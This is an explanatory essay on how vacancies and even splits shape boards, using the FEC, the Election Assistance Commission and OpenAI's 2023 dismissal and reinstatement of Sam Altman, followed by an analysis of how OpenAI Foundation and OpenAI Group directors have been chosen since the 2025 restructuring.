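Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chaired the responsible committee, welcomed the nominees and looked forward to a "timely hearing" (*McConnell Statement on FEC Nominees*). Nearly eight months later, the Senate had not held one, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). In November, former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to act and warned that Democrats could block the nominees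 "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). Even if the Senate confirmed both, the commission would have only four members, split two to two, and all four would have to agree to reach four votes.

The FEC closed 180 enforcement cases in the 12 months before it most recently lost its quorum. CBS News found in October 2026 that it had resolved none since, and that its backlog had grown in a year from 154 cases to 307. By December, 95 cases were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*.

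Outside appointers can also disagree among themselves. An earlier edition of Garrett's Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Election Commission*, refers to a reported dispute in 2019 over whether to fill one FEC vacancy or several. In that dispute, the pairing problem arose among the appointers rather than the commissioners.

An outside appointer may even leave an evenly split body with no members. The US Election Assistance Commission has four seats, and each party can hold at most two. In July 2026 Trump dismissed its two Democrats and its last Republican resigned, leaving every seat empty, according to KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). If outsiders appoint a board's directors, a tied board can't block its own appointments, but it depends on people who may fail to act or may prefer the seats empty.

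### The case for balance

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The commission's even split is meant to stop either party from using it to investigate opponents and protect allies. That would take four votes, and each party can have at most three commissioners.

The FEC's internal rules extend this protection to periods without a quorum. The remaining commissioners can still settle some administrative matters by majority vote, but a majority made up entirely of one party does not count. Garrett notes that the situation this rule covers seems to have first arisen in October 2025, when only the two Democrats were left.

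An evenly split company board has similar protection against capture. If one bloc consists of the chief executive's allies and the other of the executive's critics, neither can fill the empty seats with its own supporters, because every appointment needs at least one vote from the other bloc. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that institutions that make policies hard to replace could also help by stopping directors from swapping a good policy for a weak one for tactical reasons.

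A board can stay balanced without leaving seats empty, though. A 4–4 board blocks capture as well as a 3–3 board and has more people to share the work. Directors who sincerely want balance should therefore be willing to appoint in pairs, at least until only one seat is left.

A tie may also favor one side. When the FEC splits evenly on an enforcement case, some campaign lawyers treat the result as a chance to test the limits of the law, because the commission found no violation, while others consider the question unresolved. On a company board, a tie leaves the executives running the business, because dismissing the chief executive takes more than half the votes and allies can block it with half. An even split therefore does more to stop either bloc from packing the board than to restrain a sitting chief executive.

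## OpenAI in 2023: three empty seats and a divided board

In the first seven months of 2023, three directors left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the other six did not replace them. That November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the two sides had agreed on Altman's return and a new set of directors.

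Most early accounts of these events came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Several of those involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's suit was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

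### How nine directors became six

OpenAI began in December 2015 with two directors, Altman and Musk. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, traced the later changes through tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. Musk left in February 2018. Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million. He resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. By the end of that year the board had nine directors:

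| Director | Position | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | 2015 | November 2023 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | By the end of 2017 | November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | By the end of 2017 | November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Founder of LinkedIn and venture investor | March 2018 | January 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the website Quora | April 2018 | Stayed on |
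| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's companies | By the end of 2020 | March 23, 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | May 2021 | July 13, 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | September 2021 | November 2023 |

Most of these dates come from Loeber, but McCauley's comes from The Mendocino Voice (2026). The public records sometimes conflict. In March 2019, an OpenAI blog post listed Zilis as a director, while the company's website and its tax filing for that year listed Sue Yoon instead.

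The three directors who left in 2023 had different reasons. Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments. A reader commenting on Loeber's essay disputes this, citing a report by the news site Semafor that Altman forced Hoffman out. Hurd left to run for president. The same reader points out that Hurd had little choice, because a tax-exempt charity must stay out of political campaigns.

Zilis gave no public reason for her resignation. The comment under Loeber's essay attributes it to Musk's growing public criticism of OpenAI, though ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that she had kept secret that Musk was the father of her twins.

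The board had once recruited faster. D'Angelo joined two months after Musk left in 2018, but the board had still not replaced Hoffman ten months after he left.

### The dispute over candidates

The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reported that directors had disagreed for months about who should fill the vacancies. The newspaper's longer account, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished, drew on interviews with more than 25 people but did not name the candidates.

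TBPN Digest (2025) summarizes an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. According to that summary, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. The board wanted to add people with expertise in AI safety, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked them. One candidate worked at Open Philanthropy. The digest calls this person "Aaya Kotra", probably a garbled version of Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk there.

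It is unclear why Altman and Brockman objected. They may have worried about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic, which had already led Karnofsky to resign. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever about those ties under oath, so the company evidently thought they mattered, but this doesn't show why anyone opposed a particular candidate. It is also unclear whom Altman's side proposed, and the other directors may have blocked his candidates too.

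According to the digest, the deadlock lasted about a year. But the first of the three seats fell vacant in January, and all three were empty for only the last four months before the dismissal. If the digest is right, the directors were already arguing about new members when the board still had nine members. Or the year may include other disputes. Willison, summarizing the first New York Times article, wrote that the board had been fighting for more than a year over several matters, including replacements.

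### When the board could have been tied

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. The five are presumably Altman himself, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. The table applies that count to each stage of 2023, listing Altman's side first. Because Sutskever's loyalty is uncertain, it shows the split with him on each side.

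| Stage | Directors | If Sutskever sided with Altman | If Sutskever sided with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 9 | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| Hoffman leaves in January | 8 | 5–3 | 4–4 |
| Zilis leaves in March | 7 | 4–3 | 3–4 |
| Hurd leaves in July | 6 | 3–3 | 2–4 |

If Sutskever was on Altman's side, that side had a majority until July and could have filled the first two seats on its own. Zvi considers it a serious blunder that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. If Sutskever was instead on the side of Altman's critics, they had a majority from March and could have appointed a safety specialist over Altman's objections.

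Neither side did this, so the directors probably did not act as two fixed blocs for most of the year. They may have been looking for candidates everyone could accept, which would have let any one director hold up an appointment. Sutskever's colleagues may also not have known how he would vote. A stable three-to-three split like the one in the earlier example was possible only from July 13.

Zvi's count may also be wrong about the directors who left. If Altman did push Hoffman out, Hoffman may not have been a dependable ally. Zilis was close to Musk, who was publicly attacking the company by the time she resigned.

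### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published the paper *Decoding Intentions* through her research center at Georgetown. They praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" they thought ChatGPT's release had encouraged. Altman told Toner the paper could cause problems for OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating over its data collection. She offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He then emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her.

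Altman next called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people who knew about the conversations. When directors asked McCauley about it, she called the claim "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting identifies Sutskever as the director Altman told.

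Two other accounts describe an attempt to remove Toner. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, who reported, from an unnamed source, that Altman had played directors against each other to force her out. Toner made a similar accusation in a 2024 interview quoted by Techyes, saying Altman had lied to other directors after the paper came out.

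Sutskever confirmed part of this under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong, he said he had talked with Altman about asking Toner to leave and had supported the idea "at least at one point". He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such an article. His testimony does not show that Altman misrepresented McCauley's view, a claim that still rests on the directors' word and on anonymous sources.

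### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever had at one point agreed that Toner should go, but he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had not planned it earlier because it was not feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He said this happened after a "sequence of rapid departures", though he could not remember exactly who had left.

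Sutskever's relationship with Altman got worse in October, when Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that some directors thought Sutskever was threatening to quit, but his lawyer denied it.

In autumn 2023, Sutskever discussed his concerns about Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions go away. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

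On November 16, the four held a 15-minute video call and voted one by one to dismiss Altman. They all signed a document that ended his employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to The Verge (2026). They told Altman the next day. Minutes later they removed Brockman from the board, and he then quit as president.

The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were a majority of the six in office, but they may have been too few to act under Delaware's default rules. If the board still had nine authorized seats, they were one short of a quorum on their call, and written consent from only four of the six directors could not replace a meeting. The dismissal would then have depended on different rules in OpenAI's bylaws, or on what happened at the next day's call, when Altman's presence would have brought attendance to five. Because the settlement came quickly, this question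 never had to be resolved.

### Would removing Toner have given Altman the board?

Gwern, the pseudonymous writer whose comment Willison quoted, thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. In Gwern's view, her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing her successor and then filling the other empty seats. Gwern assumed that Altman and his colleagues all understood this.

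The vote count supports Gwern's account if Sutskever voted with Altman. Removing Toner would have taken four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, and McCauley's would have been the fourth. A director who believed McCauley wanted Toner out could have concluded that the matter was already decided, and Toner might have resigned rather than lose a vote.

With Toner gone, Altman's side would have had a majority of three to two. It could then have filled all four empty seats and widened that majority to seven to two, unless D'Angelo and McCauley had blocked the appointments by boycotting meetings.

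Without Sutskever, however, Altman would have had only two of the five remaining votes. Sutskever was already considering removing him, so he may well not have backed Altman's candidates. Altman apparently did not know this. Gwern allowed for the possibility by referring to the votes Altman "thought he" had. The reading is therefore a plausible account of what Altman could have expected to gain, but his plan, if he had one, might have failed.

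There is little direct evidence that Altman wanted Toner off the board to strengthen his own control. The reporting does not identify anyone he intended to put in her place, and he had another reason to be angry, since she had praised a competitor in a paper during a federal investigation. Sutskever also objected to the paper, and he had no interest in strengthening Altman's control. But Altman could have been sincerely angry about the paper and also seen it as a chance to gain more control.

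Sutskever's testimony lends some support to Gwern's explanation of the stalemate, that directors foresaw where the first appointment would lead. It shows that at least one director was watching how many of his colleagues were friendly to Altman. But he was thinking about dismissing Altman, not filling seats, and he did not say that such calculations kept the seats empty.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's reply

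The directors who dismissed Altman said in their announcement that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial, she described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026).

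The former directors have given several examples:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, Toner testified, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, Toner said in her 2024 interview.
- In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to the model GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account.

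McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", ABC7 News reported.

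Sutskever's testimony exposed weaknesses in the case against Altman. His memo claimed that Altman had lied about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever got this from Murati and did not check it with the company lawyer whose advice was in question. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, and was not aware that any other director had. He said that, in hindsight, secondhand knowledge should have led to further investigation. He thought the process was rushed because the directors had little experience running a board.

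This criticism applies to much of the memo, but not to everything the directors said. Toner knew firsthand, not through Murati, that the board had not heard about ChatGPT in advance. According to The Verge, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, so the directors already had concerns before the two came forward.

The directors' complaints about Altman's honesty also overlapped with the struggle over seats. If he invented McCauley's opinion to remove Toner, he both lied to the board and tried to change its membership. Several directors could reasonably have treated this as a question of trust even if they had never thought about the empty seats.

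### A settlement over seats

The four directors held every vote on the board after November 17. Under Delaware's default rules, they could have appointed new directors at once, but they did not. This suggests that filling the board with supporters was not their main reason for dismissing Altman, although they had little time to appoint anyone before their position weakened.

That evening, OpenAI's executives demanded that the directors resign. One executive, Jason Kwon, argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with her, confirmed in his deposition that she had said this.

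The four were also divided over what to do next. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" with the idea and recalled that the other three were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By November 18, the board was considering Altman's return, but it wanted to add directors who could control him. It proposed Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Altman's camp soon accepted him. On November 19, Altman's camp suggested other candidates, including Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. The two sides could not agree, and that evening the board instead named Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive.

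Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too. According to Fortune, he testified at trial that he did so to try to save the company from destruction.

D'Angelo broke the impasse on November 21 by suggesting Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman liked the idea, and with Summers on the board he was willing to give up his demand for a seat and accept an investigation. The final terms, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser described them, dealt mostly with who would sit on the board:

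| Issue | Altman's side | The directors | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old directors | Wanted them to resign | Would take Altman back if the two sides agreed on new directors | D'Angelo stayed, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left |
| New directors | Suggested Pritzker, Greene and others | Suggested Taylor and Summers | Taylor and Summers |
| A seat for Altman | Wanted one | Did not agree to one | He returned as chief executive only |
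| Review of Altman's conduct | Resisted it | Wanted one | An independent review |

The settlement also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Lopatto (2026) reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft had put forward 14 names for the new board. The board chose none of them at first. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about whether the new directors had needed Nadella's approval.

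Both sides could accept this board because neither clearly controlled it. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman, Taylor had helped both sides negotiate, and Summers wanted to be sure that he could act as a broker. The two sides also agreed on all three seats at once, so neither had to concede the first appointment. Nobody had managed such an agreement in the months before, when an empty seat did the directors little harm, but by November 21 they could have lost the company if they failed to agree.

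Summers's neutrality is open to question. According to Fortune (2023), he was a special adviser to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The new directors were also not the safety specialists Toner and McCauley had wanted. According to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned they lacked the same kind of safety experience as the people they replaced.

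Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Fortune (2024) reported that when Toner repeated her criticisms that May, OpenAI cited the review's finding that the board's decision did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This does not contradict Toner, because she also described a loss of trust. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he had been too far removed from the review to judge it.

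In March 2024, the board also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Desmond-Hellmann had been on Microsoft's list. Altman returned to the board at the same time, less than four months after giving up his demand for a seat.

### Did the empty seats cause the dismissal?

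Loeber argued that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. On votes alone, the four would still have won four to three if one had stayed and backed Altman. With two of them on his side the vote would have tied, and with all three he would have had a majority, so he would have kept his job in either case.

A seventh director allied with Altman might still have warned him or persuaded one of the four to wait. Toner said the four had acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

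Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he believed the removal became possible only after the departures. This is the strongest evidence on the point, because he was under oath and describing his own decision. In 2021, when the board had at least eight members, researchers who later left to form Anthropic tried and failed to persuade it to remove Altman, according to three unnamed people cited in the article that Willison summarized. That failure is consistent with Sutskever's account, but the board may have rejected the researchers' complaint for other reasons, such as weaker evidence.

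Filling the three empty seats would not necessarily have protected Altman. If the directors had chosen the safety specialists some of them wanted, he might have lost by a wider margin.

The vacancies also cannot explain why four directors wanted Altman to go. Their distrust grew out of his dealings with the board and his managers, some of which took place before the first seat became vacant. That distrust may have helped keep the seats empty, since directors who doubted what Altman told them had reason to doubt the candidates he favored. With only one case, there is no way to separate the effect of the vacancies from that of the distrust.

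## How OpenAI's directors have been chosen since the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit elects its own directors, as it did in 2023, when three of its board seats were vacant. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and gained the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. By September 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom made up the whole board of OpenAI Group.

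### How the Foundation elects its own directors

The early bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, make every director a member of the nonprofit. The members elect the directors each year by a majority of the members present, in person or by proxy. They also set the number of seats, fill vacancies for the rest of the term, and can remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

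OpenAI has changed at least some of these rules. The 2017 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, but the board had nine by the end of 2021. Today's procedure may differ in other ways too.

If the yearly elections continue, all the directors' terms end together. Six of the eleven could then replace the other five. A tie would keep every director in place.

The 2017 bylaws also set the quorum at a majority of the directors in office, while Delaware's default is a majority of all seats, including empty ones. On a nine-seat board with six directors, the bylaws therefore require four directors for a meeting instead of five. If this rule still applied in November 2023, the four directors who dismissed Altman had a quorum.

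Under the same rule, an even split can end by accident. If six directors are divided three to three and one misses a meeting without sending a proxy, the other side can win an election by three votes to two.

The nonprofit's founding documents contradict each other over whether it has members. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in 2015, states that the corporation "shall not have any members", while the bylaws make the directors members. Under Delaware law, a certificate overrides a conflicting bylaw. The contradiction would matter if an annual election ended in a tie, because only a member can ask the Court of Chancery for a custodian. OpenAI has evidently rewritten the certificate's statement of purpose since 2015 and may also have resolved the contradiction.

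### How the Foundation appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors through its special shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation keeps that power for as long as it holds the shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

The memorandum does not require a special majority to appoint or remove a director. Unless the Foundation's bylaws require one, a majority of the directors at a valid meeting can do either, which means six votes if all eleven attend.

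Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors of OpenAI Group, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites the company's certificate of incorporation, which allows removal by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders.

Other stockholders would find it hard to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director without the Foundation's support. The Foundation held 26% of the company when the structure took effect. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have had to support it. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could also have blocked a removal by siding with the Foundation. The share of other votes needed falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the stake may have dropped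 to 22.3% after OpenAI raised money in March 2026, in which case about 86% of the other shares would be enough.

If shareholders removed a director, they could not choose the replacement. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, but only the Foundation could fill the seats. If the Foundation's directors were deadlocked, the seats would stay empty because the company's remaining directors cannot appoint anyone.

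Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive now takes a larger share of the votes than replacing a director. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the non-employee directors to vote for the dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The report relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyers engaged him as an expert witness.

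Altman is the only employee on OpenAI Group's board. Six of the other eight directors would have to vote to dismiss him, so three could keep him in office.

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed if all take part |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a Foundation director | 11 Foundation directors | 6, if the 2017 voting rule still applies |
| Appoint or remove an OpenAI Group director | 11 Foundation directors | 6, unless the Foundation's bylaws differ |
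| Remove an OpenAI Group director by shareholder vote | OpenAI Group's shareholders | Two-thirds of the vote |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 8 OpenAI Group directors who are not employees | 6 |

The Foundation could get around the two-thirds rule. Suppose four of the company's eight directors wanted a new chief executive and the other four refused. The first four could not dismiss him on their own. But if the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board agreed with them, they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes and could replace the company directors who objected with people willing to vote for dismissal. The two-thirds rule therefore makes a sudden dismissal like that of 2023 harder, but it does not protect a chief executive who has lost the support of a majority of the Foundation's board.

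### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board decided to drop that plan after consulting civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice gives more of the credit to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In October 2025, OpenAI made similar commitments to both states, including several that restrict who can sit on the boards.

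A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a relationship disqualifies someone. The company must also have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, all made up entirely of independent directors. The California memorandum sets no independence requirement for the Foundation's board, though most of the same people serve on it.

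Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
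- moving either organization's headquarters out of California.

This list does not include ordinary appointments, resignations or unfilled seats. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but her office's public summary does not define that phrase. It might cover enlarging the board, but it probably doesn't cover a failure to appoint anyone.

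OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the state's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so the state could sue there if OpenAI missed the deadline for separating the boards, but the memorandum sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote.

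Kolter still has authority over the company through the committee, which can require the company to delay or halt a release. The California Attorney General also obtained a commitment that OpenAI Group would sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers.

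When OpenAI gave the committee its present form in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, a majority of the committee also sits on the board of the company it supervises. The agreements require only the committee's chair to stay off that board.

Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He said the committee had met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers over the company, but it does not show whether the committee ever overruled executives on a release they strongly wanted.

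### Changes of seat since March 2024

The board had seven members after the appointments of March 2024. Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined that June. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July, and Kolter joined the board in August. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025. Fidji Simo left the board that year and also took a senior job at OpenAI. The nonprofit therefore had nine directors at the restructuring, and all but Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board.

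Lawrence Summers, one of the directors chosen in the 2023 settlement, resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nobody took his place for about eight months. In June 2026, OpenAI still listed eight Foundation directors. His seat was legally vacant only if the Foundation kept nine authorized seats after he left.

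On July 21, 2026, OpenAI named David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Vélez leads the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Vince leads the American bank BNY. In September, Christiano joined the Foundation's board, but he is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. He is a researcher who once led an OpenAI team working on how to make language models behave as their developers intend.

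| Date | Change | Foundation directors | OpenAI Group directors | On both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Restructuring | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| November 2025 | Summers leaves | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| July 21, 2026 | Vélez and Vince join | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| September 2026 | Christiano joins | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The Foundation's board had an even number of members from November 2025 until Christiano's appointment, so a full vote could have tied. There is no public evidence that a vote did tie or that a dispute kept Summers's seat open. The seat was open for eight months, longer than some of the 2023 vacancies lasted before Altman's dismissal, but outsiders could not distinguish a slow search from a deadlock.

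With Christiano, the two boards in September 2026 were:

| Director | Joined | Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Director | Director |
| Sam Altman | March 2024 (returned) | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Director | Director |
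| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Director | Observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Director | Observer |

Christiano and Kolter are the two Foundation-only directors that OpenAI promised Delaware, and Christiano's appointment came about a month before the deadline.

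The California memorandum is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count and an existing director must leave the company's board. OpenAI's description of the commitment, that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, fits this stricter reading. But "current" could also mean anyone serving when the deadline arrives. Not For Private Gain read the requirement that way in 2025, when it urged OpenAI to meet it by appointing a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Adding an outsider also seems to serve the requirement's purpose at least as well as moving an existing director.

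### Whether the directors supervise themselves

The Foundation's main power over OpenAI Group is to replace the Group's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board and would be voting on themselves and their colleagues. Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would need four of the nine to join them to remove anyone. Foundation-only directors would need six of the eleven Foundation seats for a majority, but the agreements require only two such directors.

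Critics doubt that directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards can keep the two roles separate. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to hire and fire them means almost nothing. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the two boards are virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

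The shared directors' business interests sharpen the objection. Not For Private Gain counts six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom also sit on the company's board:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major customer.
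- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince lead banks that are OpenAI customers.

Only three of OpenAI Group's nine directors would be independent if all these ties counted against independence, compared with eight if only employment counted. Under the stricter test, the company would break its promise of an independent majority. A bank that buys software from OpenAI can probably find another supplier, so its chief executive may have little reason to be lenient with the company. Sierra's business depends more directly on OpenAI's products. OpenAI has not explained which directors it treats as independent or by what standard, and the directors with these ties sit on the board that decides.

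The Foundation's special shares also have a less flattering explanation. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025, OpenAI was considering extra voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. *Not For Private Gain* warns that if the directors put the company first, these rights would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The shares could serve both purposes, and which one they serve in practice depends on whom the Foundation's directors choose.

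OpenAI argues that the overlap between the two boards avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* stresses that the Foundation and the company have the same mission, so on this view a director need not choose between two loyalties. But on matters other than safety and security, the company's directors must also weigh shareholders' returns, so a shared mission does not remove the conflict.

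A better argument for some overlap is that directors need to know what the company is doing. People who sat only on the Foundation's board would depend on executives for information, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As observers, Kolter and Christiano have access to the same discussions without being responsible for the company's returns. OpenAI could reduce the overlap and still keep Foundation directors informed by making more of them observers.

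The attorneys general accepted the overlap but attached conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" and that both states would hold the company to its responsibilities. Besides the yearly training and the separate chair, the states relied on a rule that the company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. They also secured regular meetings with both organizations. Not For Private Gain says the states' authority extends to appointments, so they could intervene if Foundation directors appointed people who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them.

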